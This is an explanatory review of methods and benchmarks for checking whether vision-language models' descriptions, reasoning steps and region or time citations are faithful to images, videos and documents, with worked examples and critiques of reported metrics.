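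**Models that locate the phrase or reject it** must mark a place in the image to accept it. VBackChecker, built by Guo and colleagues, either marks the pixels that match a description or refuses and explains the mismatch. In one example, it refused to mark a tree "to the right side of the image" because the tree was on the left. When it does mark pixels, a person can see what it matched to the neon sign, which a "yes" alone wouldn't show.

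To teach the model to reject false descriptions, the researchers had other models alter details in accurate ones. The phrase-critic was trained in 2018 on swapped bird details in much the same way, but this training set was far larger, with 500,000 false descriptions and 300,000 true ones. The training raised the share of false descriptions the model caught in the test from 2% to 64%. The trained model accepted 61% of the true ones, for an overall accuracy of 62.5%. FaithScore reached 59.3%, and GPT-4o with explanations reached 68.3%.

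VBackChecker did much better on simple questions about whether an object is present. It was right 99% of the time when the absent objects were random, but only 70% of the time when they were things that usually appear alongside the objects in the picture. The objects a model is most likely to invent, such as an OPEN sign in a shop window, are therefore also the hardest for the checker to catch. A checker that works by locating things also has nothing to mark when the claim is that something is absent.

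**Span-level detection with correction** finds the wrong words and replaces them. For the shop, it would ideally change "two customers are" to "one customer is" and "neon OPEN sign" to "poster", and leave everything else alone. ZINA, the system of Wada and colleagues, sorts errors into six types: object, attribute, number, text, relation and fact (such as a wrong name for a person or place). One model proposes the wrong spans, ordinary code marks them in the original sentence, and a second model reviews each mark and suggests a correction. Code does the marking because language models tend to change text they are supposed to copy. When GPT-4o handled every step, it changed "ticket vending machines" to "ticket machines".

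One error often leads to others. A model that invents apples in its first sentence may go on to describe where they are. To build their training examples, Wada and colleagues recorded which inserted errors depended on which, then removed an error together with everything that followed from it. Recording these dependencies would also help in adding up results, since the sign's colour, text and position in the shop example all stem from one invention.

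ZINA scored 45 at detecting errors in descriptions that 211 people had annotated, while GPT-4o scored 29. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of flagged spans that are real errors with the share of real errors flagged. But every checker in this comparison also received a detailed, human-written description of the image. GPT-4o scored 27 with that description and no image, so it seems to have worked mostly by comparing two texts. Someone who has just photographed a shop doesn't have such a description, and the scores don't show how well ZINA would do without one.

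### Combining several checkers

A combination can help if the checkers make different mistakes. *VERDICT*, by Sinha, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026), uses three judges. One scores whether a reasoning step matches the image, one whether it follows logically, and one whether it stays on topic. The system then moves each judge's score part of the way towards the others:

s_i = (m_i + λ_i ŝ_i) / (1 + λ_i),

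where ŝ_i is the judge's original score, s_i is the adjusted score, m_i is the average adjusted score of the other two judges, and λ_i sets how firmly the judge holds its position. The values are 1.5 for the visual judge, 1.0 for the logical judge and 0.8 for the topic judge. A step passes if the average adjusted score is above 0.6 and the scores lie, on average, less than 0.1 from that average.

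Take the step "a neon OPEN sign hangs in the window". It's on topic and a good reason to think the shop is open, so suppose the logical and topic judges both give it 0.9, while the visual judge gives it 0.3. The plain average is 0.7, which would pass. Solving the three equations gives 0.48 for the visual judge, 0.76 for the logical judge and 0.74 for the topic judge. Their average is 0.66, but they lie 0.12 from it on average, so the step fails. (The paper states that the adjustment leaves the average unchanged. Adding up the equations shows that it preserves the sum weighted by λ, which is why the average here drops from 0.70 to 0.66.)

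If the visual judge had been wrong and scored the sign 0.8, the step would have passed easily. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails when all the judges are confidently wrong. This is a concern because the three judges are the same 7-billion-parameter model with different prompts, and that model also writes the reasoning. If it mistakes a poster for a sign while reasoning, it may well make the same mistake while judging.

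Their evidence is also indirect. The system samples three candidates for each step and keeps the best. The researchers measured whether the final answers improved, not whether the surviving claims were true. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 66.3% to 70.2%. Averaging the same judges' scores reached 68.7%, so most of the gain came from having judges at all rather than from how the system treats their disagreement.

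*Trace, Verify, and Correct* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines more varied tools. The system extracts claims about whether an object exists, where it is in the image, where it is relative to another object, and which of two objects is nearer. Grounding DINO finds the objects, a segmentation model outlines them, and another network estimates depth. The system then labels each claim as supported, contradicted or inconclusive.

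For a claim that an object exists, the system turns the estimated probability p that the object is there into a reliability score,

R = 2 |p − 0.5|,

and gives a firm verdict only if R is at least 0.75. In other words, p has to be at least 0.875 or at most 0.125. If the tools put the probability of a neon sign at 0.3, R is 0.4 and the verdict is inconclusive, even though the sign is more likely absent than present. Claims about position and depth also depend on how clearly one candidate box beats the next and how steady the depth estimate is.

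When the researchers removed the reliability test and acted on every tool output, accuracy on one benchmark fell by about four percentage points for each of three models. But rejecting unreliable outputs can leave claims inconclusive, and the system's faithfulness score ignores those claims. The score is S / (S + C), where S is the number of supported claims and C the number of contradicted ones. A justification with three supported claims, one contradicted claim and six inconclusive ones therefore scores 75%, although the tools couldn't settle most of its claims. Reports of this score should also give the share of inconclusive claims. The system covers only spatial claims, so it could check whether a sign is in the shop window but not what the sign says.

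### Finding false steps and rewriting them

Uppaal and colleagues apply the claim-by-claim procedure at the level of sentences, with a judge model and no training:

1. The model under test answers a question and writes its reasoning.
2. The judge describes the image briefly, so that it has looked at the image before it reads the reasoning closely.
3. The judge labels each sentence as perception or reasoning.
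4. The judge labels each perception sentence as faithful or unfaithful to the image.

The result is the *unfaithful perception rate*:

UPR = unfaithful perception sentences / all perception sentences

The unfaithfulness rate is the share of perception sentences that are unfaithful across a whole dataset, so long justifications count for more than short ones. Two people who labelled 300 reasoning chains from one model found an average of about 3.3 perception sentences per chain, of which 0.6 were unfaithful, a rate of about 18%. The share of chains with at least one unfaithful sentence can be much higher. If errors were independent, a rate of 18% and three perception sentences per chain would put at least one unfaithful sentence in 1 − 0.82³ = 45% of chains.

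The same check can help correct the reasoning. A detector finds the first perception sentence that misdescribes the image. The model under test then gets the question, the image, its reasoning up to and including that sentence, and a note that the sentence is wrong. It has three attempts to rewrite the sentence. It then continues from the new sentence, and the detector checks the continuation. In the shop example, "a neon OPEN sign hangs in the window" might become "a poster hangs in the window", and the model would also drop anything it had concluded from the sign.

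The researchers tried this on MMVP, a set of 300 multiple-choice questions about visual details, with ThinkLite-VL, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. They compared three detectors, one of which was ThinkLite-VL itself:

| Detector | Unfaithful perception rate | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 35.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.7% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2.1% | 32.0% |
| ThinkLite-VL | 6.5% | 33.3% |

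Claude and Qwen removed nearly the same share of false sentences, but on 300 questions, using Claude led to 14 more correct answers and using Qwen led to nine fewer. With so few questions, chance may explain part of the difference. The results on larger benchmarks are firmer. With Claude as the detector, the rate of false sentences fell from 13.4% to 4.8% on MMEvalPro, and accuracy rose from 78.7% to 82.8%. On HallusionBench, the rate fell from 22.0% to 7.9%, and accuracy rose from 55.3% to 64.3%. But OpenVLThinker, another reasoning model, lost three points of accuracy on MMVP even though its rate of false sentences dropped from 11.8% to 2.3%.

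Better evidence is only one possible reason for the gains in accuracy. The detector was a much stronger model than the one it corrected, and telling a model that its sentence is wrong gives it a hint. If a question has only a few options and the model picked one of them in the false sentence, the hint can nearly give away the answer.

The rewriting often failed. Of the 5,532 sentences sent back, the model fixed 2,096 on the first attempt, 794 on the second and 425 on the third. The other 2,217, or 40%, still failed after three attempts, and in those cases the procedure continues with the last attempt. The success rate fell with each attempt, from 38% to 23% to 16%. Uppaal and colleagues suggest that the model can't see the relevant detail well enough to describe it. Some of the successes may be faulty sentences that the detector missed, because the model has up to three chances to produce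 one that passes.

Asking a model to review its own work helps less. Using ThinkLite-VL as its own detector barely lowered the rate. When Yang and colleagues asked three models to reconsider their whole reasoning without pointing out an error, accuracy improved for one and got worse for the other two. Their own system gives the model the first claim that conflicts with the tools' findings, along with those findings, and the model rewrites its reasoning from there. With this system, average accuracy over five benchmarks rose by 4 to 12 points for all three models. On 200 questions about real-world scenes, people judged 82% of the spatial claims right before the correction and 92% after it, counting only claims with a clear verdict.

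### Where false claims appear in long reasoning

Yang and colleagues checked the spatial claims that one model, InternVL3.5-8B, made while reasoning about 500 questions from each of two benchmarks. They computed the share of claims that were true in the first part of the reasoning, then recomputed it as they included more of the reasoning, up to the whole. The share fell steadily, so later claims were false more often than earlier ones.

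There are at least two possible reasons. A late claim may build on an early false one, as with the invented apples. Or the model may describe the obvious things first and the difficult ones later, which would make the late claims worse even without early mistakes. The running share can't distinguish between these explanations.

MM-THEBench suggests a weaker link between length and false perception. Huang and colleagues tested 14 models on 1,340 questions about images and videos, each with a reference list of the steps needed to answer it. In the five models whose correlations they report in the main comparison, reasoning length and the rate of perception errors had a correlation of between 0.05 and 0.12, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation. For reasoning errors, the correlation reached 0.23, or about 5% of the variation. The researchers conclude that overthinking tends to begin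 after perception, though harder questions may also lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes.

Their method may miss many of the false claims in long reasoning. The judge model never receives the image and instead compares the reasoning with the reference list, which has about two perception steps per question. In the models whose full reasoning was visible, only 17–26% of the steps matched a correct reference step. If a model adds a neon sign to a long description and the reference list doesn't mention the window, the judge has nothing to compare the sign with. So the weak correlation may partly reflect the limits of what the judge could check.

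Other results suggest that the effect of more reasoning depends on the model and the task. Uppaal and colleagues cite *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) as evidence that training a model to reason can make it less faithful to the image. Zhou and colleagues compared direct answers with step-by-step ones. When the task was to count many similar objects or spot the change between two images, working step by step lowered accuracy for all nine Qwen and InternVL models tested both ways. But when a photo showed something odd, such as a squirrel with spikes for fur, eight of the nine did better step by step. Writing out the steps may help a model notice something unexpected but also give it more chances to miscount.

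In MM-THEBench, perception errors were the most common kind, but reasoning errors were much more strongly linked to wrong answers. Yang and colleagues found a clearer link between false spatial claims and wrong answers. InternVL3.5-8B answered 51% of questions correctly when all its spatial claims were true and 34% when at least one was false. Difficult photos could cause both the false claims and the wrong answers, so the gap doesn't show how many wrong answers the false claims caused.

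### Facts that come with citations

So far the checker has had to search the whole image for each fact. Wan and colleagues study models that must also state where the evidence is. A model watches a video with sound, answers a question about it, and attaches a citation to each sentence that describes something observable. Each citation gives the kind of evidence and the time, for example the audio from 0:42 to 0:46.

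Their method, MuRGAT, first discards sentences that only draw conclusions. It splits the cited sentences into single facts, and each fact inherits all the citations of its sentence. A judge model then decides whether the cited segments together establish the fact, and which of them contribute to it. The overall score combines three quantities:

- *Coverage* is the share of checkable sentences that have a citation.
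- *Recall* is the share of facts that their citations fully establish.
- *Precision* is the share of citations that support their fact.

score = coverage × 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, a reply about a security video of the shop might contain five checkable sentences, four of which each state one fact and give two citations. Coverage is then 80%. If the citations establish three of the four facts, recall is 75%, and if four of the eight citations are relevant, precision is 50%. The other factor in the formula, which the researchers call attribution, is 60%, so the score is 0.8 × 60 = 48.

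The researchers ran this on 100 questions from each of two video benchmarks. Even the best models failed to establish roughly 30–35% of their claims. Two Gemini models did equally well on the answers to Video-MMMU, a set of questions about educational videos, but had very different scores:

| | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| Coverage | 88.2% | 63.4% |
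| Attribution | 64.5 | 67.3 |
| MuRGAT score | 56.9 | 41.8 |

Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than Gemini 3 Flash because it left more than a third of its checkable sentences without any citation. The citations it did give were slightly better than Flash's. Missing citations make an answer harder to check, but they aren't fabricated evidence. The breakdown therefore doesn't support Wan and colleagues, who take this gap as a sign that stronger models often answer from what they already know and invent citations to match.

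Clearer cases of invention came from models that can process video frames but not sound. Up to 31.6% of their citations pointed to the audio. These models may have inferred some of the cited content from the frames, but they can't have heard it. Finding citations to an input that the model never received doesn't require a judge model.

Adding citations after the answer has mixed effects. On WorldSense, where most questions ask what can be seen or heard, it raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 51.7 to 65.2. On Video-MMMU, where the questions need more reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash's attribution fell from 63.4 to 44.9. Wan and colleagues found that models adding citations this way tend to attach abstract reasoning steps to arbitrary moments in the video. Having the model work through a structured program that looks up and verifies evidence along the way raised the WorldSense score by 9.6 points on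 average but lowered accuracy by 7.4 points.

More reasoning effort had no consistent effect either. On WorldSense, Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 69.7 at the lowest setting to 64.4 at the highest, while Gemini 3 Pro's rose by 6.1 points between its low and high settings.

A model can get a low score for citing the wrong time for a real event as well as for inventing an event. Suppose it writes that a customer enters the shop at 0:10, but the video shows the customer entering at 0:30. The citation fails, just as it would if nobody had entered at all. To distinguish the two errors, the checker has to search the rest of the video.

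## Checking the regions a model cites

A citation to the wrong moment of a video can point away from something that really happened, and a box on a photo can go wrong in the same way. If a model writes "the lights are on" and boxes the doormat, the claim is true but the citation is misplaced. If it writes "a neon OPEN sign" and boxes the poster, the citation leads to something real but the claim is false. A region citation therefore needs a check of the place as well as a check of what the model wrote about it:

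1. Convert the pointer to pixels. Reject it if it can't be right, for example because the box lies outside the image or the document has no such page.
2. Cut out the region and check the claim against the crop.
3. If the claim fails, check it against the whole image. If it's true somewhere else, the citation is misplaced. If it's true nowhere, the evidence is fabricated.
4. If a person or a program has marked where the evidence is, measure how well the two regions match.

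In step 2, checking a relation requires a crop that shows both of the things being related. A crop showing only the customer can't confirm that "the customer is at the counter."

### Boxes, points, crops and numbers

The simplest region citation is a box that the model writes into its reply as four numbers. Conventions for these numbers vary. In *Grounded Chain-of-Thought for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) give the left edge, top edge, width and height as fractions of the image. In *CiteVQA*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) ask for the left, top, right and bottom edges on a scale from 0 to 1000.

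A checker that assumes the wrong coordinate convention can fail a perfect citation. Suppose a lamp in the shop photo fills the box [100, 100, 300, 300], which runs from pixel 100 to pixel 300 both across and down. If the checker reads the last two numbers as width and height, its box runs to pixel 400 and has an area of 90,000 instead of 40,000. The IoU drops from 1 to 40,000 / 90,000 = 0.44, which is below the commonly used threshold of 0.5 for a match.

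A point is a pair of coordinates, and the checker tests whether it falls on the evidence. The point (200, 200) falls on the lamp, but it doesn't show whether the model is citing the lamp, its bulb or the ceiling behind it. However, a model can't get credit by citing everything, because one point can't cover the whole photo. A point at the centre, (500, 400), misses the lamp.

If the model uses a zoom tool, the log of its requests shows which crops it received, but outsiders can't always get the log. In *Traceable Evidence Enhanced Visual Grounded Reasoning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) couldn't score the regions that OpenAI's o3 looked at because they didn't have access to its reasoning.

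Another method is to number the candidate regions in advance and have the model cite a number. In *MagiC*, Wu, Seoh and colleagues (2025) draw numbered boxes on each photo, and the model refers to them as "R1", "R2" and so on. If a photo has five boxes and the model cites R7, the citation is invalid, and this can be checked without looking at the photo. The model doesn't need to be able to draw boxes itself, but the numbered boxes show it where evidence might be, and it can't cite anything outside them.

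| Citation | What a checker can verify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Page number | The page exists and contains the evidence | Which part of the page the model means |
| Numbered element | The element exists and contains the evidence | Whether the model would have found it without the numbering |
| Point | The point falls on the evidence | How much around the point the model means |
| Box in the text | The box has the right position and size | Whether the model relied on that part of the image |
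| Crop from a zoom tool | As for a box, and the model received the crop | Whether the crop affected the answer |

A model can cite a region while it is still reasoning or after it has answered. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *An LMM for Precisely Grounding Elements in Documents*, contrast sentences that use a box as part of the reasoning ("Bbox 1 states clearly that") with sentences that add one as a label ("The number of deals is 4 [Bbox 1]"). They train their model on the first kind. A box can influence the answer only if it comes before it, and even then it may not.

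### What an overlap score measures

The lamp from the earlier example is at [100, 100, 300, 300] in a photo 1000 pixels wide and 800 high. If a model cites [150, 100, 350, 300], the box is the right size but 50 pixels too far to the right, and the IoU is 0.6, as it was for the box on the poster. If the model cites the whole photo instead, the shared area is the lamp's 40,000 pixels and the combined area is 800,000, so the IoU is 0.05.

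Yet the whole photo contains all of the lamp, while the box with an IoU of 0.6 cuts off a quarter of it. Some other boxes show how far the two measures can diverge:

| Cited region | IoU | Share of the lamp inside it |
|---|---|---|
| The lamp's box, moved 50 pixels to the right | 0.60 | 75% |
| The lamp's box, moved 80 pixels to the right | 0.43 | 60% |
| The lamp with a margin of 50 pixels on every side | 0.44 | 100% |
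| The whole photo | 0.05 | 100% |
| A 40 × 40 box around the bulb | 0.04 | 4% |

Someone checking the claim would probably prefer the box with the margin, but it fails at a threshold of 0.5, while the box that cuts off part of the lamp passes. In a document, the missing quarter might be the column that names a table's rows, and without it nobody can tell what the numbers refer to. But a checker that only tests whether the crop contains the evidence will always accept the whole photo. A box around only the bulb fails both tests, although the bulb may be enough to confirm that the light is on. It's therefore worth reporting the IoU, the share of the evidence inside the box, and the box's size relative to the image.

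The 0.5 threshold is also stricter for small things. If a box has the right size but sits s pixels to one side of a target w pixels wide, then

IoU = (w − s) / (w + s),

which falls below 0.5 once s is more than a third of w. That allows an error of 66 pixels for the lamp. For a line of text 20 pixels high, a vertical error of 7 pixels is already too much.

This may partly explain why models do so badly at locating text. On a test Lu and colleagues ran, GPT-5.2 scored 1 out of 100 at locating single words and 15 at locating paragraphs. But the size of the text can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini-3-Flash scored about the same on words (27) as on paragraphs (30).

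People also draw different boxes around the same evidence. According to Ma and colleagues, the annotators of an earlier document benchmark, ViDoRe V3, had an average IoU of only 0.50 with each other, because some boxed a paragraph where others boxed a sentence. A careful human citation could easily count as a miss when scored against a reference box like these.

When a model cites several boxes, the score also depends on how the checker pairs them with the reference boxes. Suppose the reference boxes mark the lamp and the customer, and the model draws five almost identical boxes around the lamp. If every box can count as a match for the lamp, precision is 100%. Lu and colleagues instead allow each reference box to match only one cited box. Only one of the five then matches, so precision is 20%. Recall is 50% either way, because the model never cited the customer.

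A model can put a box in the right place but misdescribe what is in it, as with the poster called a neon sign, or describe something correctly but misplace the box. *MagiC* has real examples of both errors. GPT-4o mini chose the right region and described the soap dispenser in it, but then looked for a painting "nearby", although the painting was in the same region. Gemma 3 correctly described a dark piece of furniture under a television but placed it in region R2 instead of R5.

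### Documents: from a page to a paragraph

Region citations are most useful in long documents, since a reader given only the name of a 40-page report may have to search all of it. Models have also had the most trouble with long documents. In *VISA*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) gave models screenshots of Wikipedia pages and asked for a short answer and a box around the passage, table or list that supported it. Qwen2-VL-72B, with no special training, got 60.4% of the answers right but only 1.5% of the boxes. Some of the wrong boxes may be due to the output format rather than a failure to find the evidence.

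After training on such examples, a much smaller 7-billion-parameter model got 65.2% of the answers and 54.2% of the boxes right. It did best on passages from the first screen-length page (75.6%) and worse on later passages (50.1%) and on tables and other non-passage content (36.8%). When the researchers trained the model to choose among three documents, its box accuracy on the same questions was 37.7%.

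The skill also transferred rather poorly to another kind of page. The model that got 54.2% of the boxes right on Wikipedia got 27.8% right on pages from medical papers. A version that wrote coordinates as fractions of the page did slightly better on Wikipedia (56.4%) but almost never found the right box on the medical papers (0.1%). A model can evidently learn where answers tend to be on one kind of page, and how to write their coordinates, without learning to cite evidence in general.

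Ma and colleagues also looked at 50 failures one by one. In 43, the model had boxed the wrong section of the document. In four, the box was in roughly the right place but badly drawn. In the other three, the box covered something smaller or larger than the reference, such as one cell of a table, though a reader might be happy with a citation to one cell.

### CiteVQA

*CiteVQA* is a much larger test of the same ability, with newer models. It has 1,897 questions on 711 PDFs in English and Chinese, from seven fields including finance, medicine and law. The documents average 40.6 pages, and nearly half the questions involve more than one document.

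The researchers built it almost entirely with software:

1. A parser splits every page into elements, such as a paragraph, a table or a figure, and records a box for each.
2. A model searches the elements and collects a package of evidence.
3. A model writes a question and answer from the package, using templates taken from real questions.
4. Another model has to answer the question from the package alone. If it can't, the question goes.
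5. Qwen3-VL-235B tries to answer with no document at all. If it can, the question goes too.
6. The researchers mask one element of the package at a time. If a strong model then gets the answer wrong, the masked element is *crucial evidence*. Questions with no crucial element are dropped.

A parser draws the boxes, so they're more consistent than boxes drawn by people, but the model being tested has to follow the same conventions. It is instructed to cite a complete paragraph, table or figure, never a single row, and to give captions separate boxes.

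Three measurements go into the main score. *Recall* (Rec) is the share of the crucial elements that a cited box matches with an IoU of at least 0.5. *Relevance* (Rel) is a judge model's rating, from 0 to 5, of how well the cited regions support the answer. *Answer correctness* (Ans) is a judge's rating of the answer, also from 0 to 5. For each question, the *strict attributed accuracy* is then

SAA = 1 if Ans ≥ 4 and (Rel ≥ 4 or Rec ≥ 0.6), and 0 otherwise.

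To reach a recall of 0.6, a model must find the crucial element if a question has only one, both if it has two, and at least two if it has three. The alternative condition, a relevance of at least 4, credits good evidence that isn't on the list.

Ma and colleagues tested 20 models. The table gives five of them, with the answer ratings multiplied by 20 to fit a scale of 100:

| Model | Answer score | Crucial pages cited | Recall | SAA |
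|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 86.1 | 87.9% | 66.0% | 76.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 84.5 | 91.8% | 45.4% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 83.4% | 31.0% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 57.8% | 11.3% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 49.9% | 7.7% | 17.5% |

Qwen3.6-Plus answers about as well as Gemini-3.1-Pro, but it cites adequate evidence for a right answer less than a fifth of the time, compared with three quarters of the time for Gemini.

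Part of the gap between models may come from their inputs. Gemini received the PDFs directly and GPT-5.4 received full-resolution pages, while Qwen3-VL-235B received pages shrunk to at most 1024 × 1024 pixels. When the researchers halved the number of pixels in those pages, Qwen3-VL-235B's answer score fell only from 72.3 to 66.8, but its SAA fell from 22.5% to 11.8%. So a model can still read a page at a resolution too low for it to cite the page accurately. Resolution doesn't explain the result for Qwen3.6-Plus, which received full-resolution pages.

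### How often a right answer has a bad citation

GPT-5.4's answer score of 87.1 is an average rating, while its SAA of 59.0 is a share of questions, so the difference doesn't show that it miscites 28% of the questions, or about a third of its right answers. Suppose a model's citations are all perfect, and its answers are rated 5 on half of the questions and 3 on the other half. Its answer score is 80 and its SAA is 50%, a gap of 30 with no miscited answers. If every answer were rated 4 instead, the answer score would still be 80, but the SAA would be 100%.

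The paper's breakdown of failures allows a better estimate. Ma and colleagues sorted the questions with an SAA of 0 into four groups:

- The answer was wrong.
- The answer was right, but the citation was to the wrong page, or there was no box.
- The answer and the page were right, but the box was on the wrong element.
- The answer, page and element were right, but the box was imprecise.

The wrong-page and wrong-element groups made up 34.8% to 51.7% of failures, depending on the model, and imprecise boxes another 1% to 5%. Right answers with failed citations were therefore between 36% and 57% of all failures. GPT-5.4 failed on 41% of the questions. If its share of these failures falls within that range, 15% to 23% of all its replies had a right answer and a failed citation, which is 20% to 28% of its right answers. The same calculation gives 55% to 66% of right answers for Qwen3-VL-235B and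 10% to 15% for Gemini-3.1-Pro.

The researchers take the small share of imprecise boxes as evidence that the models cite the wrong evidence rather than draw badly. That's true of boxes that are slightly off. To count as imprecise, a box had to have an IoU of at least 0.3 with a crucial element, or to cover at least half of the smaller of the two boxes:

overlap / area of the smaller box ≥ 0.5.

This second measure is lenient, since the whole shop photo and the box around the bulb would both score 1 for the lamp. But a box that is placed one paragraph too low fails completely and counts as the wrong element, even if the model read the right paragraph but wrote down the wrong coordinates.

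One of the paper's examples looks like that. The question asked for the hourly rates of two jobs in each of five optional contract years. GPT-5.4 gave all ten rates correctly but drew its box on a different price table, where the first rate is $145 instead of $170. The answer almost certainly didn't come from the table it cited. Most likely, the model read the right table and pointed to the wrong one. This is just as bad for a reader, because the cited table contradicts the answer, but the difference matters to a developer because improving the model's reading wouldn't fix the error.

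The instructions may have added to the problem, because they include example boxes whose horizontal and vertical coordinates seem to be swapped. One marks a table caption with a box 14 units wide and 306 high, a plausible shape for a caption only if the axes are swapped. A model that copied this pattern would put its boxes in the wrong part of the right page, and the breakdown would mostly count them as wrong elements. It's unclear whether the examples misled any model, but they can't explain citations to the wrong page, which were common among the weaker models.

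### Evidence that appears twice

Masking one element at a time finds evidence that is necessary for the answer, but it misses evidence that appears twice. Suppose the package contains a table that gives a company's revenue and, below it, a paragraph that repeats the figure. If only one is masked, the strong model still answers correctly from the other. Neither element therefore counts as crucial, although masking both would make the question unanswerable. If the question needs no other evidence, it drops out of the benchmark.

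The opposite error can occur when the package contains only the table but the same figure appears again 20 pages later. The table then counts as crucial, and a model that cites the later page gets no credit for recall, even though its evidence is good. Masking elements in pairs would catch the first error but require more tests, since a package with ten elements has 45 pairs. Catching the second would require searching the whole document.

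The relevance condition is meant for such cases, and it has a large effect on scores. GPT-5.4's average recall was 31.0%, so it can have reached a recall of 0.6 on at most 52% of the questions (31.0 / 0.6). At least 7 of its 59 points, and probably many more, therefore come from citations that didn't match the crucial evidence but that the judge rated relevant. Some of these may be duplicates that support the answer. Others may be mistakes by the judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, which was also one of the models tested. On 200 questions, its average ratings were close to those of human experts.

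Earlier document systems leave more of the checking to a judge or to the reader. Ma and colleagues describe MAVIS, which attaches a citation to each sentence but points only to a whole document. They also describe FinRAGBench-V, which cites blocks of financial reports but has no reference boxes for its questions, so a judge model has to decide whether each cited block is good enough.

### Do right boxes go with right answers?

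In photographs, the text around the evidence helps a model less, and the target may be tiny. Wu and colleagues tested 12 models on 994 questions that identify an object through its relation to other objects, such as one asking for the colour of a figurine next to a mouse near a keyboard. They ran every question twice, once with the answer before the bounding box and once with the box first. A box counts as right if its IoU with the reference box is above 0.5.

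| Model | Right answers, answer first | Right boxes, answer first | Right answers, box first | Right boxes, box first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.1% | 64.3% | 52.0% | 72.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 74.8% | 39.6% | 9.6% | 75.4% |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 67.0% | 47.2% | 61.4% | 59.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 75.7% | 16.5% | 72.8% | 16.2% |

Qwen2.5-VL-72B can find the right region three quarters of the time, but only 40% of the time after it has already answered. So a low score for citations given after the answer doesn't mean the model can't locate the evidence. When the model had to give the box before the answer, only 9.6% of its answers were right, probably because of formatting problems. It got 23% of the yes-or-no questions right, far below what guessing would give, so many of its replies presumably contained no usable answer. The researchers report that the smallest Qwen model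 often failed to follow the box-first instructions.

To combine answers and boxes, Wu and colleagues define *answer-grounding consistency*:

consistency = both right / (both right + only the answer right + only the box right)

Consistency applies the IoU formula to questions instead of pixels. It divides the number of questions where both the answer and the box are right by the number where at least one is right. In the answer-first order, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the highest consistency (56.8%), compared with 39.0% for the 72B version. LLaVA-OneVision-72B, which had the most right answers, reached 15.8%.

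The name suggests a link between what the model boxes and what it answers, but a model can score well without one. If a share A of the answers and a share G of the boxes are right and the two are unrelated, both will be right on A × G of the questions. The consistency is then

AG / (A + G − AG).

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B in the answer-first order, this gives the last column:

| Questions | Right answers | Right boxes | Consistency | Consistency if unrelated |
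|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes, such as a colour | 73.6% | 72.5% | 59.8% | 57.5% |
| Yes-or-no judgements | 87.9% | 56.3% | 51.5% | 52.3% |
| Naming an object | 57.8% | 64.1% | 59.1% | 43.7% |

When asked to identify an object, the model draws a right box more often when its answer is right (about 78% of the time) than when it is wrong (45%). On the other two kinds of question, right boxes are about as common with wrong answers as with right ones. The model may guess the colour of a plate correctly while boxing the wrong plate, or box the right plate and misjudge its colour.

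The same calculation helps interpret the effects of training. After training on examples whose reasoning contains boxes, LLaVA-13B's consistency rose from 13.1% to 61.8%, and its share of correct answers rose from 70.6% to 76.4%. On attribute questions, its consistency was 58.0%, but it would have been 55.1% even if its boxes and answers were unrelated. So the training made the boxes far more accurate, and on these questions that accuracy explains almost all of the higher consistency.

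### Choosing evidence without having to draw it

A model can get a low box score because it draws boxes badly or because it chooses the wrong evidence. *MagiC* separates the two by having models choose among numbered boxes. The relevant boxes come partly from recordings of where people looked when they answered the same question correctly. Each photo also has at least three distractor boxes, usually around objects that matter for some other question. The test has 698 questions. Its score, F1, combines precision (the share of cited boxes that are relevant) and recall (the share of relevant boxes that the model cites) with the same formula as the attribution score for video citations.

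Gemma 3 12B had the highest F1, averaged over questions, at 67.7%. GPT-4.1 answered by far the most questions correctly (71.8% by the stricter of two standards) and had an F1 of 63.7%. The reasoning model QvQ had a recall of 89.4% but a precision of only 47.4%, because it tended to go through every box, even after finding the answer.

A model that cites too many regions can still get a fairly high F1. If a photo has three relevant boxes and three distractors, a model that cites all six has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 67%, which is about as high as the best average in the paper. To catch this, a checker should report precision separately and compare each model with one that cites everything.

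Across the 15 models in the researchers' table, the correlation between F1 and the stricter answer score is about 0.4, and it drops to about 0.2 without Llama 3.2 90B, which did badly on both. These correlations support a weaker conclusion than the researchers' claim that accuracy rises almost linearly as models focus on the relevant regions. A comparison across models also can't show that citing better regions makes any one model answer better.

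Training results show a similar pattern. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 5,534 automatically generated examples raised its F1 for naming the right boxes from 43.2% to 82.2%, but raised its answer score only from 51.0% to 58.1%.

The human annotations show what the region score leaves out. Annotators reviewed 8,403 reasoning steps and corrected 2,700, about a third. In one case, the model was asked the colour of a bottle next to a plate. It placed the plate in the wrong region and the bottle on the wrong side of the plate, but still correctly answered "red".

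### Small targets in crowded photos

Wang and colleagues' TreeBench has 405 multiple-choice questions about high-resolution photos full of objects. The objects the questions ask about cover only 3% of the image on average. Two leading models generated most of the questions, eight human experts selected, rewrote or replaced them, and the researchers removed any question that four strong models all got right. More than half of the questions require the model to reason further after finding these objects, such as working out what is to the left of a person in the photo from that person's point of view.

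No model reached 60%. The best, o3, got 54.8% right and Gemini-2.5-Pro got 54.1%. These are models from mid-2025 or earlier. The paper reports region scores only for three open models that write boxes as they reason:

| Model | Right answers | Average IoU |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes-7B | 37.5% | 0.30 |
| Pixel-Reasoner-7B | 39.0% | 0.36 |
| TreeVGR-7B | 50.4% | 0.44 |

The researchers trained TreeVGR, their own model, with a reward for accurate boxes. The three models rank in the same order on both measures, but three models are too few to show much. Comparing individual questions is more informative. Wrong answers tended to go with a low IoU on perception questions, but the connection was weaker on reasoning questions.

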